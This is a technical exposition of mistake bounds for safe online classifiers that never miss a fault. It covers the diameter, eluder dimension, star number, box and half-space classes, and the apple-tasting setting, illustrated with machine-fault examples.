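FP-complexity is a property of a classifier. Syed and colleagues bound it for SafeCl by a property of the concept class, the diameter. The diameter of F, written d_F, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input can still be positive when all the earlier ones are negative. In symbols, it is the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_m such that, for every t from 1 to m, some concept f in F has

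f(x_t) = +1 and f(x_s) = −1 for every s < t.

Different values of t may use different concepts.

The readings 61, 62, …, 76 form such a sequence for the machine whose threshold lies between 60 and 75 degrees. A threshold of 60 makes 61 a fault, a threshold of 61 makes 62 a fault and 61 fine, and so on up to a threshold of 75, which makes 76 a fault and every lower reading fine. No such sequence is longer, because readings up to 60 can never be faults, each new reading must be higher than the last, and no reading can follow 76, which is a fault under every possible threshold. The diameter is therefore 16.

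### The upper bound

SafeCl makes at most d_F false positives. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let z₁, …, z_m be the inputs on which SafeCl raises false alarms, in order.
2. When z_t arrives, N consists of z₁, …, z_{t−1}, because SafeCl adds an input to N only after a false alarm.
3. SafeCl predicts positive on z_t, so F contains a concept that labels z_t positive and z₁, …, z_{t−1} negative.
4. This is true for every t, so z₁, …, z_m is a sequence of the kind in the definition, and m ≤ d_F.

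The bound on false positives does not depend on the number of rounds, so it is the same whether the machine runs for a week or for thirty years.

### The lower bound, and a difference of one

An adversary can always force at least d_F − 1 false positives. Take a longest sequence x₁, …, x_d, where d = d_F. By definition, some concept labels the last input positive and all the others negative. The adversary makes this the true concept and presents the first d − 1 inputs in order. For each of these inputs, F contains a concept that labels it positive and the earlier ones negative, so SafeCl wrongly predicts positive.

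Every other safe classifier must make the same false positives in this run, even if it uses positive labels, because all the labels here are negative.

SafeCl's FP-complexity is therefore either d_F or d_F − 1. It equals d_F exactly when some concept in F labels every input of some longest sequence negative. In the machine example, it is d_F − 1 = 15. Making 16 false alarms would require readings of 61 to 76 all to be healthy, which no threshold up to 75 allows, but a threshold of 75 allows 15.

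Suppose the operator also allows that the machine may never fail, which adds the all-negative concept to F. SafeCl's predictions don't change, because it only searches for concepts that label the new input positive, and the diameter doesn't change for the same reason. But the adversary can now make the all-negative concept the true one, so the FP-complexity rises to exactly d_F, which is 16 for the machine.

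These figures assume the worst-case true concept as well as the worst-case inputs. If the machine's threshold is 65, only readings from 61 to 65 can cause false alarms, so there are at most five.

### What safety costs in small classes

In one example, readings run from 1 to 1,000, and the machine is faulty at every reading from some unknown value upwards, or never, which gives 1,001 concepts. If the machine is never faulty and the readings arrive in increasing order, SafeCl makes 1,000 false positives. The halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes on any sequence and none on this one, because at every reading at least half of the concepts still consistent with the labels predict no fault.

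But all nine of halving's mistakes can be misses. In the truck contest, a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs 500, so nine misses would cost 4,500 and SafeCl's 1,000 false alarms would cost 10,000. SafeCl's worst case here costs less than halving's only if a miss costs more than about 111 times as much as a false alarm.

If exactly one of n states is faulty, any ordering of the states is a sequence of the required kind, so the diameter is n and the FP-complexity is n − 1.

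If the labels are swapped, exactly one of the n states is healthy. The first state in a sequence can be positive, and the second can be positive when the first is negative. A third would require the first two to both be healthy, which no concept allows, so the diameter is 2. The FP-complexity is 1, because a false alarm can occur only the first time the healthy state appears.

Swapping the labels never changes the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, and both are 1 for either version of this class. The diameter depends on which label the classifier must not miss, so swapping the labels can reduce it from 1,000 to 2.

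The machine with n warning lights has diameter n, because each input in a sequence must have a light on that was off in all the earlier inputs. For this machine, requiring safety does not increase the worst-case number of mistakes.

The proofs imply that SafeCl's FP-complexity is at least the Littlestone dimension and at most |F| − 1. The lower bound holds because SafeCl makes no false negatives, so its FP-complexity bounds its total mistakes. For the upper bound, each false positive comes with a concept that labels that input positive and the inputs of earlier false positives negative, so these concepts all differ from one another and from the true concept. A learner that follows any concept in the version space has the same upper bound.

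### The diameter as a chain of safe sets

If every concept labels every input, the diameter also equals the number of steps in the longest chain of safe sets in which each set strictly contains the one before.

A sequence of the required kind produces such a chain, because each x_t lies outside the safe set of the earlier inputs but inside the safe set once it is added to them. Conversely, any strictly growing chain of safe sets yields such a sequence if we pick, at each step, an input that the previous set lacks. The earlier picks all lie in the previous safe set. Adding members of N's safe set to N does not enlarge that safe set, so the safe set of the earlier picks cannot contain the new input. Some concept therefore labels the new input positive and the earlier ones negative.

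For the machine, the chain starts with the readings up to 60, grows by one degree at a time to the readings up to 75, and then expands to all readings, for a total of 16 steps. The last step requires a negative label for 76, which no threshold in the class assigns, so correct labels produce at most the first 15 steps.

*Learning in an Echo Chamber* proves the mirror-image fact for the closure algorithm and uses it in a game where halving loses its advantage. In each round, the adversary may reveal the true label or replay a label that one of the learner's earlier classifiers gave the input. Only mistakes on true labels count. If a learner has already predicted both labels on an input and both could still be correct, the adversary can replay either one indefinitely, so the learner never finds out which is true. The closure algorithm avoids this because it changes its prediction on any input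 at most once. For thresholds on N readings, it makes at most N mistakes. If the game lasts long enough, an adversary can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to N. The long chain therefore makes many mistakes unavoidable in this game, whether or not the learner needs to be safe.

### Two reasons for a large diameter

The diameter is a special case of the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced to analyse learners that choose among options and see only the reward of the option they chose. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study a version for concepts with two labels. Given a reference concept, called the centre, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some concept in F disagrees with the centre on that input but agrees with it on all the earlier ones.

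If the centre is the all-negative concept, disagreeing with it means labelling positive, so the definition of the eluder dimension becomes that of the diameter d_F. Li and colleagues require the centre to belong to F. Adding the all-negative concept to F meets this requirement without changing the diameter, so d_F is always the eluder dimension of the enlarged class around that concept.

Two other quantities bound it. With the all-negative concept as the centre, they are as follows:

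- The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs in which each input can be the only positive one.
- The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for every t, some concept labels x_t and all later inputs positive and all earlier inputs negative.

Both conditions are stricter than the one for the diameter, which does not restrict the labels of later inputs. The diameter is therefore at least as large as either quantity.

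The class with one faulty state among 1,000 is a pure star. Once it includes the all-negative concept, its star number is 1,000 and its threshold dimension is 1. Thresholds on 1,000 readings have the reverse values, since no threshold makes the lower of two readings faulty and the higher one fine. (Li and colleagues give the star number of thresholds around this centre as 2, but their definition gives 1. The value 2 is correct around a threshold in the middle of the range.)

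Li and colleagues prove that these two patterns account for every large diameter. If k is the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, then

k ≤ d_F ≤ 4ᵏ.

The upper bound follows from Ramsey's theorem. The proof takes a longest sequence, with its concepts f₁, f₂ and so on, and draws a line between every two inputs. The line between x_i and a later x_j is red if f_i labels x_j positive, and blue if f_i labels it negative. Inputs joined only by blue lines form a star, because each one's concept labels all the others negative, and inputs joined only by red lines form a threshold sequence. By Ramsey's theorem, for k at least 1, any 4ᵏ points with every pair joined in one of two colours include more than k points joined in a single colour. A diameter above 4ᵏ would therefore force a star or a threshold sequence longer than k, which contradicts the choice of k.

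If the star number and threshold dimension are both at most 3, the eluder dimension is at most 64. Li and colleagues use randomly constructed classes to show that the gap can be exponential, with an eluder dimension of N while the other two are only of order log N. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, states the qualitative result that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the other two are.

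In a star, a healthy input gives SafeCl no information about whether the others are healthy. In a threshold sequence, one healthy input can determine whether many others are healthy, but an adversary can present the inputs in the order that reveals the least.

### Inputs in random order

Random inputs remove much of the second problem. Suppose that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the machine has an unknown temperature threshold. The counting argument for the machine with two gauges becomes simpler here, because a healthy reading can cause a false alarm only by being the highest so far. The t-th healthy reading does so with probability at most 1/t. The expected number of false alarms in T rounds is therefore at most

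1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T,

which is about ln T + 0.58. For 1,000 rounds this is 7.5, and for a million it is 14.4.

The argument does not depend on how many thresholds are possible. If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the diameter is infinite and an adversary can force false alarms forever, but a million random readings still produce at most 14.4 false alarms on average. If the machine is always healthy and the readings are spread evenly over the interval, the average is exactly this sum, so SafeCl's average number of false alarms does grow logarithmically with the number of readings.

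*Learning in an Echo Chamber* extends the result to every intersection-closed class. Up to a constant factor, the closure algorithm's expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most the smaller of the threshold dimension and d log T, where d is the VC dimension. Swapping the labels gives the same bound on SafeCl's expected number of false positives for every union-closed class. For any other class, d is instead the VC dimension of the union closure, which consists of all unions of the concepts' positive regions.

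Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, prove that this VC dimension equals the star number of the original class around the all-negative labelling. Their proof has two parts:

1. *Taking unions does not create larger stars.* Suppose a union of concepts labels one input of a set positive and the rest negative. At least one concept in the union labels that input positive, and none of them labels any of the others positive. That single concept can replace the union.
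2. *In a union-closed class, the largest star has the size of the VC dimension.* If each input in a set can be the only positive one, then unions of the corresponding concepts produce every combination of labels with at least one positive. Conversely, if the class can label a set in every possible way, it can make each input the only positive one.

The second part also needs a concept that labels the whole set negative. Devale and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of the star number, but the concept need not be negative outside the set. For the class in which exactly one of n states is faulty, any n − 1 states qualify, because the remaining state can be the faulty one. The full set of n states does not qualify, because no concept in this class labels every state negative. The star number is therefore n − 1, which equals the VC dimension of the union closure. The same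 requirement accounts for the difference between d_F − 1 and d_F in the count of false positives.

Let s be the star number in this sense. Together, the two results imply that, for every concept class, SafeCl's expected number of false positives over T independent inputs is at most a constant times the smaller of d_F and s log T. Applying the d/t bound of Helmbold and colleagues to the union closure gives a bound with an explicit constant, s(1 + ln T).

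The second term no longer contains the threshold dimension, but it does contain the star number. If one of 1,000 equally likely states is faulty, the first 1,000 draws still produce about 632 false alarms on average.

Syed and colleagues proposed, as future work, to supplement their worst-case guarantees with stronger ones for inputs from a "benign" distribution. When s is finite, the combined bound gives such guarantees for the classifier itself under any fixed distribution, benign or not.

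The bound does not carry over directly to the whole search system. The system's guarantee uses the worst-case number of false positives and assumes that the events it detects are some distance apart, which independent inputs cannot ensure. The spacing assumption is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because SafeCl's false positives depend only on the negative inputs, so only those need to be independent draws, however the positive ones are spaced.

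When s is infinite, the number of false positives depends on the distribution. Suppose the machine is healthy when its d measurements fall in some unknown convex region. The safe set is then the convex hull of the readings labeled healthy so far. If the healthy readings all lie on a circle, no reading is in the hull of the others, so every new one causes a false alarm.

*Learning in an Echo Chamber* excludes such cases by assuming that the readings come from a bounded region and that their probability density never exceeds some constant. If each reading consists of d measurements, with d at least 2, the expected number of mistakes over T readings then grows no faster than T^((d−1)/(d+1)), and for some distributions it grows that fast. Ignoring constant factors, this bound for a million readings is 100 mistakes with two measurements and about 81,000 with ten.

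### If the learner chooses the order

Some learners can choose what to examine next, such as an inspector with a list of machines to check. Devale and colleagues study a learner that sees all n inputs in advance and picks which one to predict in each round. One of their algorithms never misses a positive and makes at most (s/c) ln n false positives, where c is a constant of at least 0.38.

The algorithm keeps every labelling of the remaining inputs that the union closure allows and that fits the labels received so far. It then predicts positive on the input that is positive in the most labellings. Known results on union-closed families guarantee that this input is positive in at least 38% of the labellings, so each false positive eliminates at least that share. There are at most about nˢ labellings at the start, which limits the number of false positives. Once all the remaining inputs are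 negative in every surviving labelling, the algorithm predicts negative on all of those inputs.

For thresholds, the algorithm starts with the highest reading and works downwards. The first healthy reading causes a false alarm and shows that every lower reading is healthy too, so there is never a second false alarm.

The following table gives the number of false alarms when each of 1,000 inputs appears once and the true concept is the worst possible. The figures for the first two orders are for SafeCl, the figure for the third is for the algorithm of Devale and colleagues, and 7.5 is an average.

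| Concept class | Diameter | Star number | Adversary's order | Random order | Learner's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, including "never faulty" | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one faulty state | 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| Exactly one healthy state | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two classes have the same diameter, but only the first benefits from a favourable order. An operator who expects ordinary rather than adversarial data therefore learns more from the star number than from the diameter.

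### How hard the diameter is to compute

Suppose F is a finite table with a row for each concept, a column for each input and a label in each cell. Computing the diameter means finding the longest sequence of columns that meets the definition. Manurangsi (2026) proves in *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index* that a problem of this form is NP-complete.

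He states it for graphs with two groups of vertices. A semi-ladder is a sequence of pairs, each with one vertex from each group. No edge joins the two vertices in a pair, but an edge joins the first vertex of each pair to the second vertex of every earlier pair. Let the first group be the concepts and the second the inputs, with an edge wherever a concept labels an input negative. Each concept in a semi-ladder then labels its own input positive and every earlier input negative, so the longest semi-ladder has length d_F. Anyone can check a proposed sequence quickly, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every table and every k, whether the diameter is at least k.

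Approximating the diameter is also hard if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm substantially faster than exponential can tell satisfiable logical formulas of a standard type from formulas in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. It would follow that no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the diameter to within a constant factor, or even within a power of log n, where n is the number of rows and columns. It would also follow that no algorithm can reliably tell a diameter of at least k from one of at most √k, even if its running time may grow arbitrarily fast with k, as long as it stays polynomial in the size of the table.

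Manurangsi's results also cover the FP-complexity, which equals the threshold dimension of the class's closure once the labels are swapped. He proves that this dimension is NP-hard to compute. He also finds the same difference of one, as the dimension can be one less than the length of the longest semi-ladder if the table has no concept that gives every input the same label.

A related quantity, the extended threshold dimension, determines the number of mistakes in the replay game up to a constant factor. A learner in that game may choose a default label for each input separately, and Manurangsi proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best choice unless P = NP. A safe classifier doesn't have this choice because its default must be positive for every input.

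This doesn't make SafeCl slow to run on such a table, because its search takes only one pass through the rows for each new input. The hard part is working out in advance how many false positives to allow for. In classes with a simple structure, a short argument can replace the search for that number, as it did for thresholds and warning lights. Geometric arguments do the same for boxes and half-spaces with a margin. The bound on the diameter grows in proportion to the number of features for boxes and exponentially for half-spaces.

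## Computing the safe set for boxes and half-spaces

SafeCl can search a finite table of concepts row by row, but it can't do this for boxes or half-spaces because there are infinitely many of them. Syed and colleagues show that for both classes, SafeCl can instead build one shape from the past negatives and measure how far the new input lies from it.

Both classes have a margin δ, so each concept gives neither label in the gap beside its boundary.

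### Boxes

Suppose the machine has d features instead of two, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. Its normal ranges again form a box, R. The concept for R labels an input negative if it lies in R, and positive if at least one feature is δ or more outside its normal range. All other inputs are in the gap. Syed and colleagues also used boxes in their search experiment.

Let R(N) be the smallest box that contains the past negatives. SafeCl predicts negative exactly when every feature of the new input x is less than δ outside its range in R(N). The proof has two directions:

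1. *If every feature is less than δ outside, x is safe.* Every box that contains N also contains R(N), so x is less than δ outside that box too. No concept that labels N negative can label x positive.
2. *If some feature is δ or more outside, x is not safe.* The concept for R(N) itself labels N negative and x positive.

Syed and colleagues describe the rule as predicting negative "within δ" of the box, which includes a distance of exactly δ. By their definition, an input at exactly that distance can be positive, so the rule must predict negative only at distances less than δ. The difference matters if a sensor rounds its readings to multiples of δ.

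Suppose δ is 0.1 and the temperatures of the past negatives run from −0.2 to 0.3. A temperature of 0.38 does not cause an alarm by itself, but 0.45 does, whatever the other features are. SafeCl stores only the two ends of each feature's range, 2d numbers in total, and makes at most 2d comparisons per prediction.

The diameter follows from counting how often the box can grow. In a sequence of the kind that defines the diameter, each input after the first lies at least δ outside the smallest box around the earlier ones, so it stretches at least one side of that box by δ or more. Each side starts with length 0 and can never exceed 2, so it can stretch by δ at most 2/δ times. With d sides and one initial input, the diameter is at most

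1 + d⌊2/δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the O(d/δ) bound of Syed and colleagues with its constants filled in.

An adversary can reach this number. It starts with an input whose features are all −1. It then raises the first feature by δ at a time until it can go no further, then the second feature, and so on. If the true box covers the whole range of every feature, each of these inputs is a false alarm. For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, the diameter and the FP-complexity are both 201.

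### Half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It suits a machine that is faulty when a weighted sum of its features is too high, if the operator knows neither the weights nor the limit. Inputs are now points at distance at most 1 from the origin. A concept is a direction w of length 1 and a limit b between −1 and 1. It labels x positive if w·x ≥ b + δ and negative if w·x < b − δ. The gap extends δ on each side of the boundary, so it is 2δ wide.

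SafeCl stores the convex hull of the past negatives and predicts negative exactly when a new input x lies within 2δ of the hull. Let x* be the point of the hull closest to x, and let D be the distance between them.

1. *If D is at most 2δ, x is safe.* Suppose some concept labels N negative and x positive. Every past negative has w·z < b − δ. The point x* is a weighted average of past negatives, so w·x* < b − δ as well. Since w·x ≥ b + δ, the difference w·(x − x*) exceeds 2δ. But w has length 1, so this difference cannot exceed D, which contradicts D ≤ 2δ.
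2. *If D is more than 2δ, x is not safe.* Let w point from x* towards x, and place the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to w. No point of the hull lies further in the direction w than x*, because otherwise moving from x* towards that point would bring us closer to x. The whole hull is therefore at least D/2 below the boundary, and x is D/2 above it. Since D/2 is more than δ, this concept labels N negative and x positive.

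Syed and colleagues prove the second direction with the separating hyperplane theorem, which states that a flat boundary can separate any two convex sets that do not meet. The closest point gives the same boundary directly.

In an example with two features and δ = 0.1, the past negatives are (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), so the hull is a triangle. SafeCl predicts negative on (0.4, 0.4), which is about 0.14 from the triangle, but raises the alarm on (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.28 away. The smallest box around the same negatives contains both inputs, so the box version of SafeCl predicts negative on both.

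### Computing the distance to the hull

If the past negatives are z₁, …, z_n, the distance from x to their hull is the smallest value of

‖x − (λ₁z₁ + … + λ_n z_n)‖,

where the weights λ_i are at least 0 and add up to 1. This is a convex quadratic optimization problem with one variable per stored negative, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. They don't need a list of the hull's faces, which would be impractical, since in ten dimensions the number of faces can grow as fast as n⁵.

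The solver can also stop as soon as it finds a point of the hull within 2δ of x, which proves that x is safe, or a direction that separates x from the hull by more than 2δ, which proves that x is not safe. If rounding errors leave the answer unclear, predicting positive preserves the guarantee.

The support vector machine, a standard batch classification method, solves the same problem. As *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) explains, its hard-margin version finds the boundary with the largest minimum margin to the training data. When the training data are the past negatives and the single positive x, that margin is D/2, so SafeCl raises the alarm exactly when the margin exceeds δ.

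### The packing bound

Syed and colleagues bound the diameter for half-spaces by counting how many balls fit into a larger ball. Take any two inputs in a sequence of the required kind. Some concept labels the later one positive and the earlier one negative, so they are more than 2δ apart. Balls of radius δ around all the inputs therefore do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + δ. In d dimensions, volume is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so m inputs satisfy mδᵈ ≤ (1 + δ)ᵈ. The diameter is therefore at most

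(1 + 1/δ)ᵈ.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, this is 11¹⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, compared with 201 for boxes. An operator with one reading per second would need more than 800 years to see that many inputs, so the bound is not useful at this size.

The bound is also loose because it uses only the distances between pairs of inputs. Each input must be more than 2δ from the entire hull of the earlier ones, which is a much stronger condition.

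We can use that condition by changing the radius to 1, so that the region contains all points within distance 1 of the hull. Each new input expands the region to include the ball of radius 1 around it. Because the input lies more than 2δ beyond the old hull, a cap of this ball at least 2δ high sticks out of the old region, and the region grows by at least the cap's volume. The region stays inside a ball of radius 2, which has 2ᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. If a cap of height 2δ makes up a fraction c of its ball, the diameter is therefore at most 2ᵈ/c. For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, c is about 0.0005, which lowers the bound from 26 billion to about two million.

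### Exponential growth is real

Syed and colleagues state that the exponential dependence on d cannot be improved. Their lower bound shows that the search system's losses must depend on the diameter, but it does not show that the diameter grows exponentially with d. An example with points spread over a sphere shows that it does.

Suppose a set of points on the unit sphere satisfies u·v < 1 − 2δ for every two distinct points u and v. For each point u, the concept with direction u and limit 1 − δ labels u positive, because u·u = 1, and labels all the other points negative. Each point can therefore be the only positive one, so the diameter is at least the number of such points that fit on the sphere.

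Li and colleagues use the same arrangement for a class of functions common in neural networks. They estimate that (1/(4δ))^(d/2) points fit, or about 98 for d = 10 and δ = 0.1.

A classical argument, described in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Jenssen, Joos and Perkins, 2018), gives a higher number. If we add points until no more fit, every place on the sphere is within a fixed angle of some chosen point, so the circular caps of that angle around the points cover the sphere. The number of points is therefore at least 1 divided by the share of the surface that one cap covers. For δ = 0.1 the angle is about 37 degrees, and in ten dimensions a cap covers about 0.16% of the surface, so at least 643 points fit. An adversary can therefore force at least 642 false alarms.

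The following table gives the diameters for δ = 0.1. The figures for half-spaces are bounds, and the larger ones are rounded.

| Features | Boxes, exact | Half-spaces, at least | Half-spaces, at most | Packing bound (1 + 1/δ)ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 36 | 3,738 | 161,051 |
| 10 | 201 | 643 | 2.0 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 401 | 149,000 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |

When d is large, each extra feature multiplies the lower bound by about 1.7, the improved upper bound by about 3.3, and the packing bound by 11. The exact diameter is probably hard to find, since even the number of points that fit on the sphere is unknown in general. Jenssen and colleagues improve the classical lower bound by a factor proportional to d, but the gap to the best upper bound remains exponential.

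The exponential growth comes from ruling out every miss. The perceptron, a classic online algorithm, may make both misses and false alarms. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) gives the perceptron's mistake bound as 1/γ² in any number of dimensions, for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin with a margin of γ on each side. Adding a constant feature allows for an unknown limit b and raises the bound to 4/δ², which is 400 mistakes for δ = 0.1. With 20 features, SafeCl may raise more than 100,000 false alarms, while the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes, but any of those mistakes may be a miss.

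Learners that allow both kinds of error also handle data that no half-space fits perfectly better. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) compares a learner with the best half-space in hindsight, counting an error for that half-space whenever an input is on the wrong side or within γ of the boundary. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most about √(T·d·log(1/γ)) more errors, a bound that grows only with the square root of the number of features, d.

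### What the margin does

Without a margin, the diameter for half-spaces is infinite in two or more dimensions. Given any finite set of points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one point from the others, so any one of them can be the only positive. The adversary can therefore present as many such points as it wants, and SafeCl raises a false alarm at every one except possibly the last.

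With a margin of 0.1, the line must leave a gap 0.2 wide between the point and the others, so a circle of radius 1 has room for at most nine such points. With a margin of 0.01, it has room for 31.

Without a margin, an adversary can defeat every learner, because the Littlestone dimension of half-spaces is infinite even in the plane, as Blondal and colleagues note. Random inputs help ordinary learners because the VC dimension of half-spaces is finite, but they do not help SafeCl if the healthy readings all lie on a circle.

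With a margin, an input can give information about the boundary just by occurring. In the example with temperatures from −0.2 to 0.3, an input at 0.38 whose other features are normal must be negative, because it can be neither positive nor in the true concept's gap. A variant of SafeCl could add it to N without a label, which would extend the range to 0.38 and prevent a false alarm at 0.45.

This variant is safe if the gap is empty but riskier if it is not. Suppose the temperature drifts up by 0.08 at a time. Each reading extends the box enough to include the next, so the variant never raises the alarm, even after the machine starts to fail. SafeCl extends the box only after a confirmed false alarm, so it raises the alarm as soon as the temperature is 0.1 or more above the range.

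Even SafeCl can miss a fault inside the gap. If the true range ends at 0.3, for example, a temperature of 0.38 might already be a fault. The operator therefore has to choose δ small enough that no fault occurs that close to the normal range. For boxes, halving δ roughly doubles the worst-case number of false alarms. For half-spaces with ten features, halving δ multiplies the lower bound from the sphere by about 20.

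### Convex regions and random inputs

If the operator knows only that the healthy region is convex, with no margin, the safe set is the convex hull of the past negatives. Under the conditions given earlier for random readings, the bound from *Learning in an Echo Chamber* implies that the expected number of false alarms over T healthy readings grows no faster than T^((d−1)/(d+1)) for d ≥ 2.

The rate comes from the same counting argument as for boxes, with the hull's corners in place of the box's sides. The chance that the t-th healthy reading causes a false alarm is the expected number of corners of the hull of all t readings, divided by t. A box always has 2d sides, but a hull usually keeps gaining corners as readings accumulate.

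Brunel (2017), in *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities*, bounds both the number of corners and how much of the region the hull misses. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* uses his results to show that the chance of a false alarm at the t-th healthy reading is at most a constant times t^(−2/(d+1)). Summing over T readings gives a bound of order T^((d−1)/(d+1)) on the expected number of false alarms.

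The share of healthy readings that cause false alarms therefore tends to zero, but slowly when there are many features. If we ignore the constant factor, the chance of a false alarm at the millionth reading is 0.01% with two features and about 8% with ten. To halve that chance, the operator needs about 2.8 times as many healthy readings with two features and 45 times as many with ten.

The expected missing volume also depends on the region's shape. *A universal deviation inequality for random polytopes* (2013) reports that, for points drawn uniformly from the region, it is largest for ellipsoids and smallest for simple polytopes. Hulls and polytopes both have flat sides, but a hull needs many corners to follow a curved boundary closely.

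The same rate applies to half-spaces with a margin, because the healthy inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, and that side is convex. All earlier healthy readings are within 2δ of the stored hull, and so is every point in the hull of those readings. A reading that causes a false alarm must therefore lie outside the hull of all earlier healthy readings, so it would cause a false alarm under the convex rule too. With a margin, the total also cannot exceed the diameter, however long the machine runs.

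Allowing any convex region leads to many more false alarms if the healthy region is in fact a box. With ten features and a million random healthy readings, the box rule without a margin raises at most about 236 false alarms on average. The earlier estimate for convex regions, which ignores the constant, was about 81,000. But the convex rule stays safe if the region is convex but not a box.

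## Learning when labels arrive only after a positive prediction

The learner receives the true label only when it predicts positive. False alarms and misses both count as mistakes, even though the learner never finds out about the misses. For example, a mechanic might open a machine to check for a fault only when an alarm sounds. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this kind of problem apple tasting, because a person learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

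Raman and colleagues give spam filtering as an example. Users read the messages the filter lets through but rarely check the ones it blocks. Devale and colleagues mention hiring, where a company learns much more about the applicants it interviews than about the ones it turns away.

Ordinary learners can fail badly in apple tasting. In the earlier temperature example, the halving algorithm misses a fault at 66 degrees. No label arrives after this miss, so the votes stay the same. If the reading stays at 66, halving misses the fault in every round. Its bound of four mistakes assumes that it receives a label after each one.

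SafeCl avoids this problem because its negative predictions are correct while its guarantee holds, and it uses only the labels on its false alarms. It therefore predicts exactly as it would if every label arrived, and the diameter still bounds its mistakes. It helps that the cautious prediction, positive, is also the one that brings a label, which is not true in every application.

### Converting an ordinary learner

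Raman and colleagues describe a general way to adapt other learners to this setting, which they credit to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. It converts a deterministic learner that makes at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives when it sees every label. The converted learner predicts positive whenever the original does. When the original predicts negative, the converted learner still predicts positive with probability p = √(M₋/T), where T is the number of rounds. It passes every label it receives to the original learner, which ignores rounds without labels.

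The expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The mistakes come from three sources:

1. *The original learner's false alarms.* Each of these brings a label, so there are at most M₊.
2. *The random alarms.* There are at most pT on average, which equals √(T·M₋).
3. *The misses.* Whenever the original learner is about to miss a positive, a random alarm catches it with probability p. Each catch therefore takes 1/p attempts on average. After M₋ catches the original learner has no misses left to make, so the expected number of misses is at most M₋/p, which is also √(T·M₋).

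If M₋ = 0, then p = 0 and the conversion changes nothing. The second term disappears, and so does the dependence on T. Both SafeCl and the learner that monitors n warning lights have M₋ = 0, so the latter still makes at most n mistakes.

Even a few possible misses can greatly raise the mistake bound of a converted algorithm. Halving can make up to four misses on the temperature example, so its converted version has a bound of 4,004 mistakes over a million rounds, while SafeCl makes at most 15.

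### Trading a few misses for fewer false alarms

How many false alarms a learner must accept depends on how many misses it is allowed. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long gave a strategy for this trade-off in the ordinary setting, where the learner sees every label. *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints* (Littlestone and Long, 1993) described an optimal algorithm for keeping the two counts within a given constraint. Raman and colleagues later related the trade-off to a measure of the concept class.

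Their measure uses the same kind of tree as the Littlestone dimension, in which every path of answers fits some concept, but they end each path once it contains w positive answers. The Apple Littlestone dimension at width w, written AL_w, is the depth of the deepest such tree. If AL_w is finite, a learner that sees every label can guarantee at most w − 1 misses and at most AL_w false positives.

The learner tracks the version space and the number of misses it is still allowed. When the surviving concepts disagree about an input, the learner predicts positive if a negative label would lower the dimension of the version space, because even a false alarm then reduces the dimension. Otherwise it predicts negative, and a miss reduces the number it has left. Once no more misses are allowed, a negative label always lowers the dimension, so the learner predicts positive whenever any surviving concept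 labels the input positive.

The earlier machine with 1,000 readings is faulty from some unknown value upwards, or never, which gives 1,001 possible concepts. If the learner is allowed one miss, each path ends at its second positive answer, so a tree of depth d has 1 + d + d(d−1)/2 paths. Each path needs its own concept, and because thresholds are ordered, they fit any tree with no more paths than there are concepts. The 1,001 concepts are therefore enough for d = 44 but not for d = 45. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column uses the penalties from the truck contest, 10 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss.

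| Misses the learner can afford | False alarms, at most | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 44 | 940 |
| 2 | 18 | 1,180 |
| 3 | 12 | 1,620 |

Allowing a single miss helps the learner a great deal. The learner predicts negative on readings that only a few of the surviving thresholds classify as faulty. If such a prediction turns out to be wrong, only those few thresholds remain, so the learner can be fully cautious from then on.

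These figures assume that the operator is told about the miss. In apple tasting, the learner has to find it by raising random alarms, and the conversion increases the bound to AL_w + 2√((w−1)T). For one miss, the bound is 44 + 2√T, which exceeds SafeCl's 1,000 after about 228,000 rounds.

### Effective width and three rates

For some classes, AL_w is infinite when w is small and finite when w is larger. Raman and colleagues define the effective width W as the smallest w for which AL_w is finite. W is infinite if no such w exists, which happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

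Setting w = W in the bound above gives a learner that makes at most AL_W + 2√((W−1)T) mistakes on average. Raman and colleagues also prove that every learner, randomized or not, can be forced to make at least √((W−1)T)/8 mistakes once T is at least W − 1. As T grows, the best achievable number of mistakes therefore follows one of three rates. Θ means that the number is within constant factors of the expression in brackets, where the constants depend on the class.

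| Effective width | Best rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Θ(1) | exactly one healthy state |
| finite, at least 2 | Θ(√T) | exactly one faulty state among infinitely many |
| infinite | Θ(T) | a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1 |

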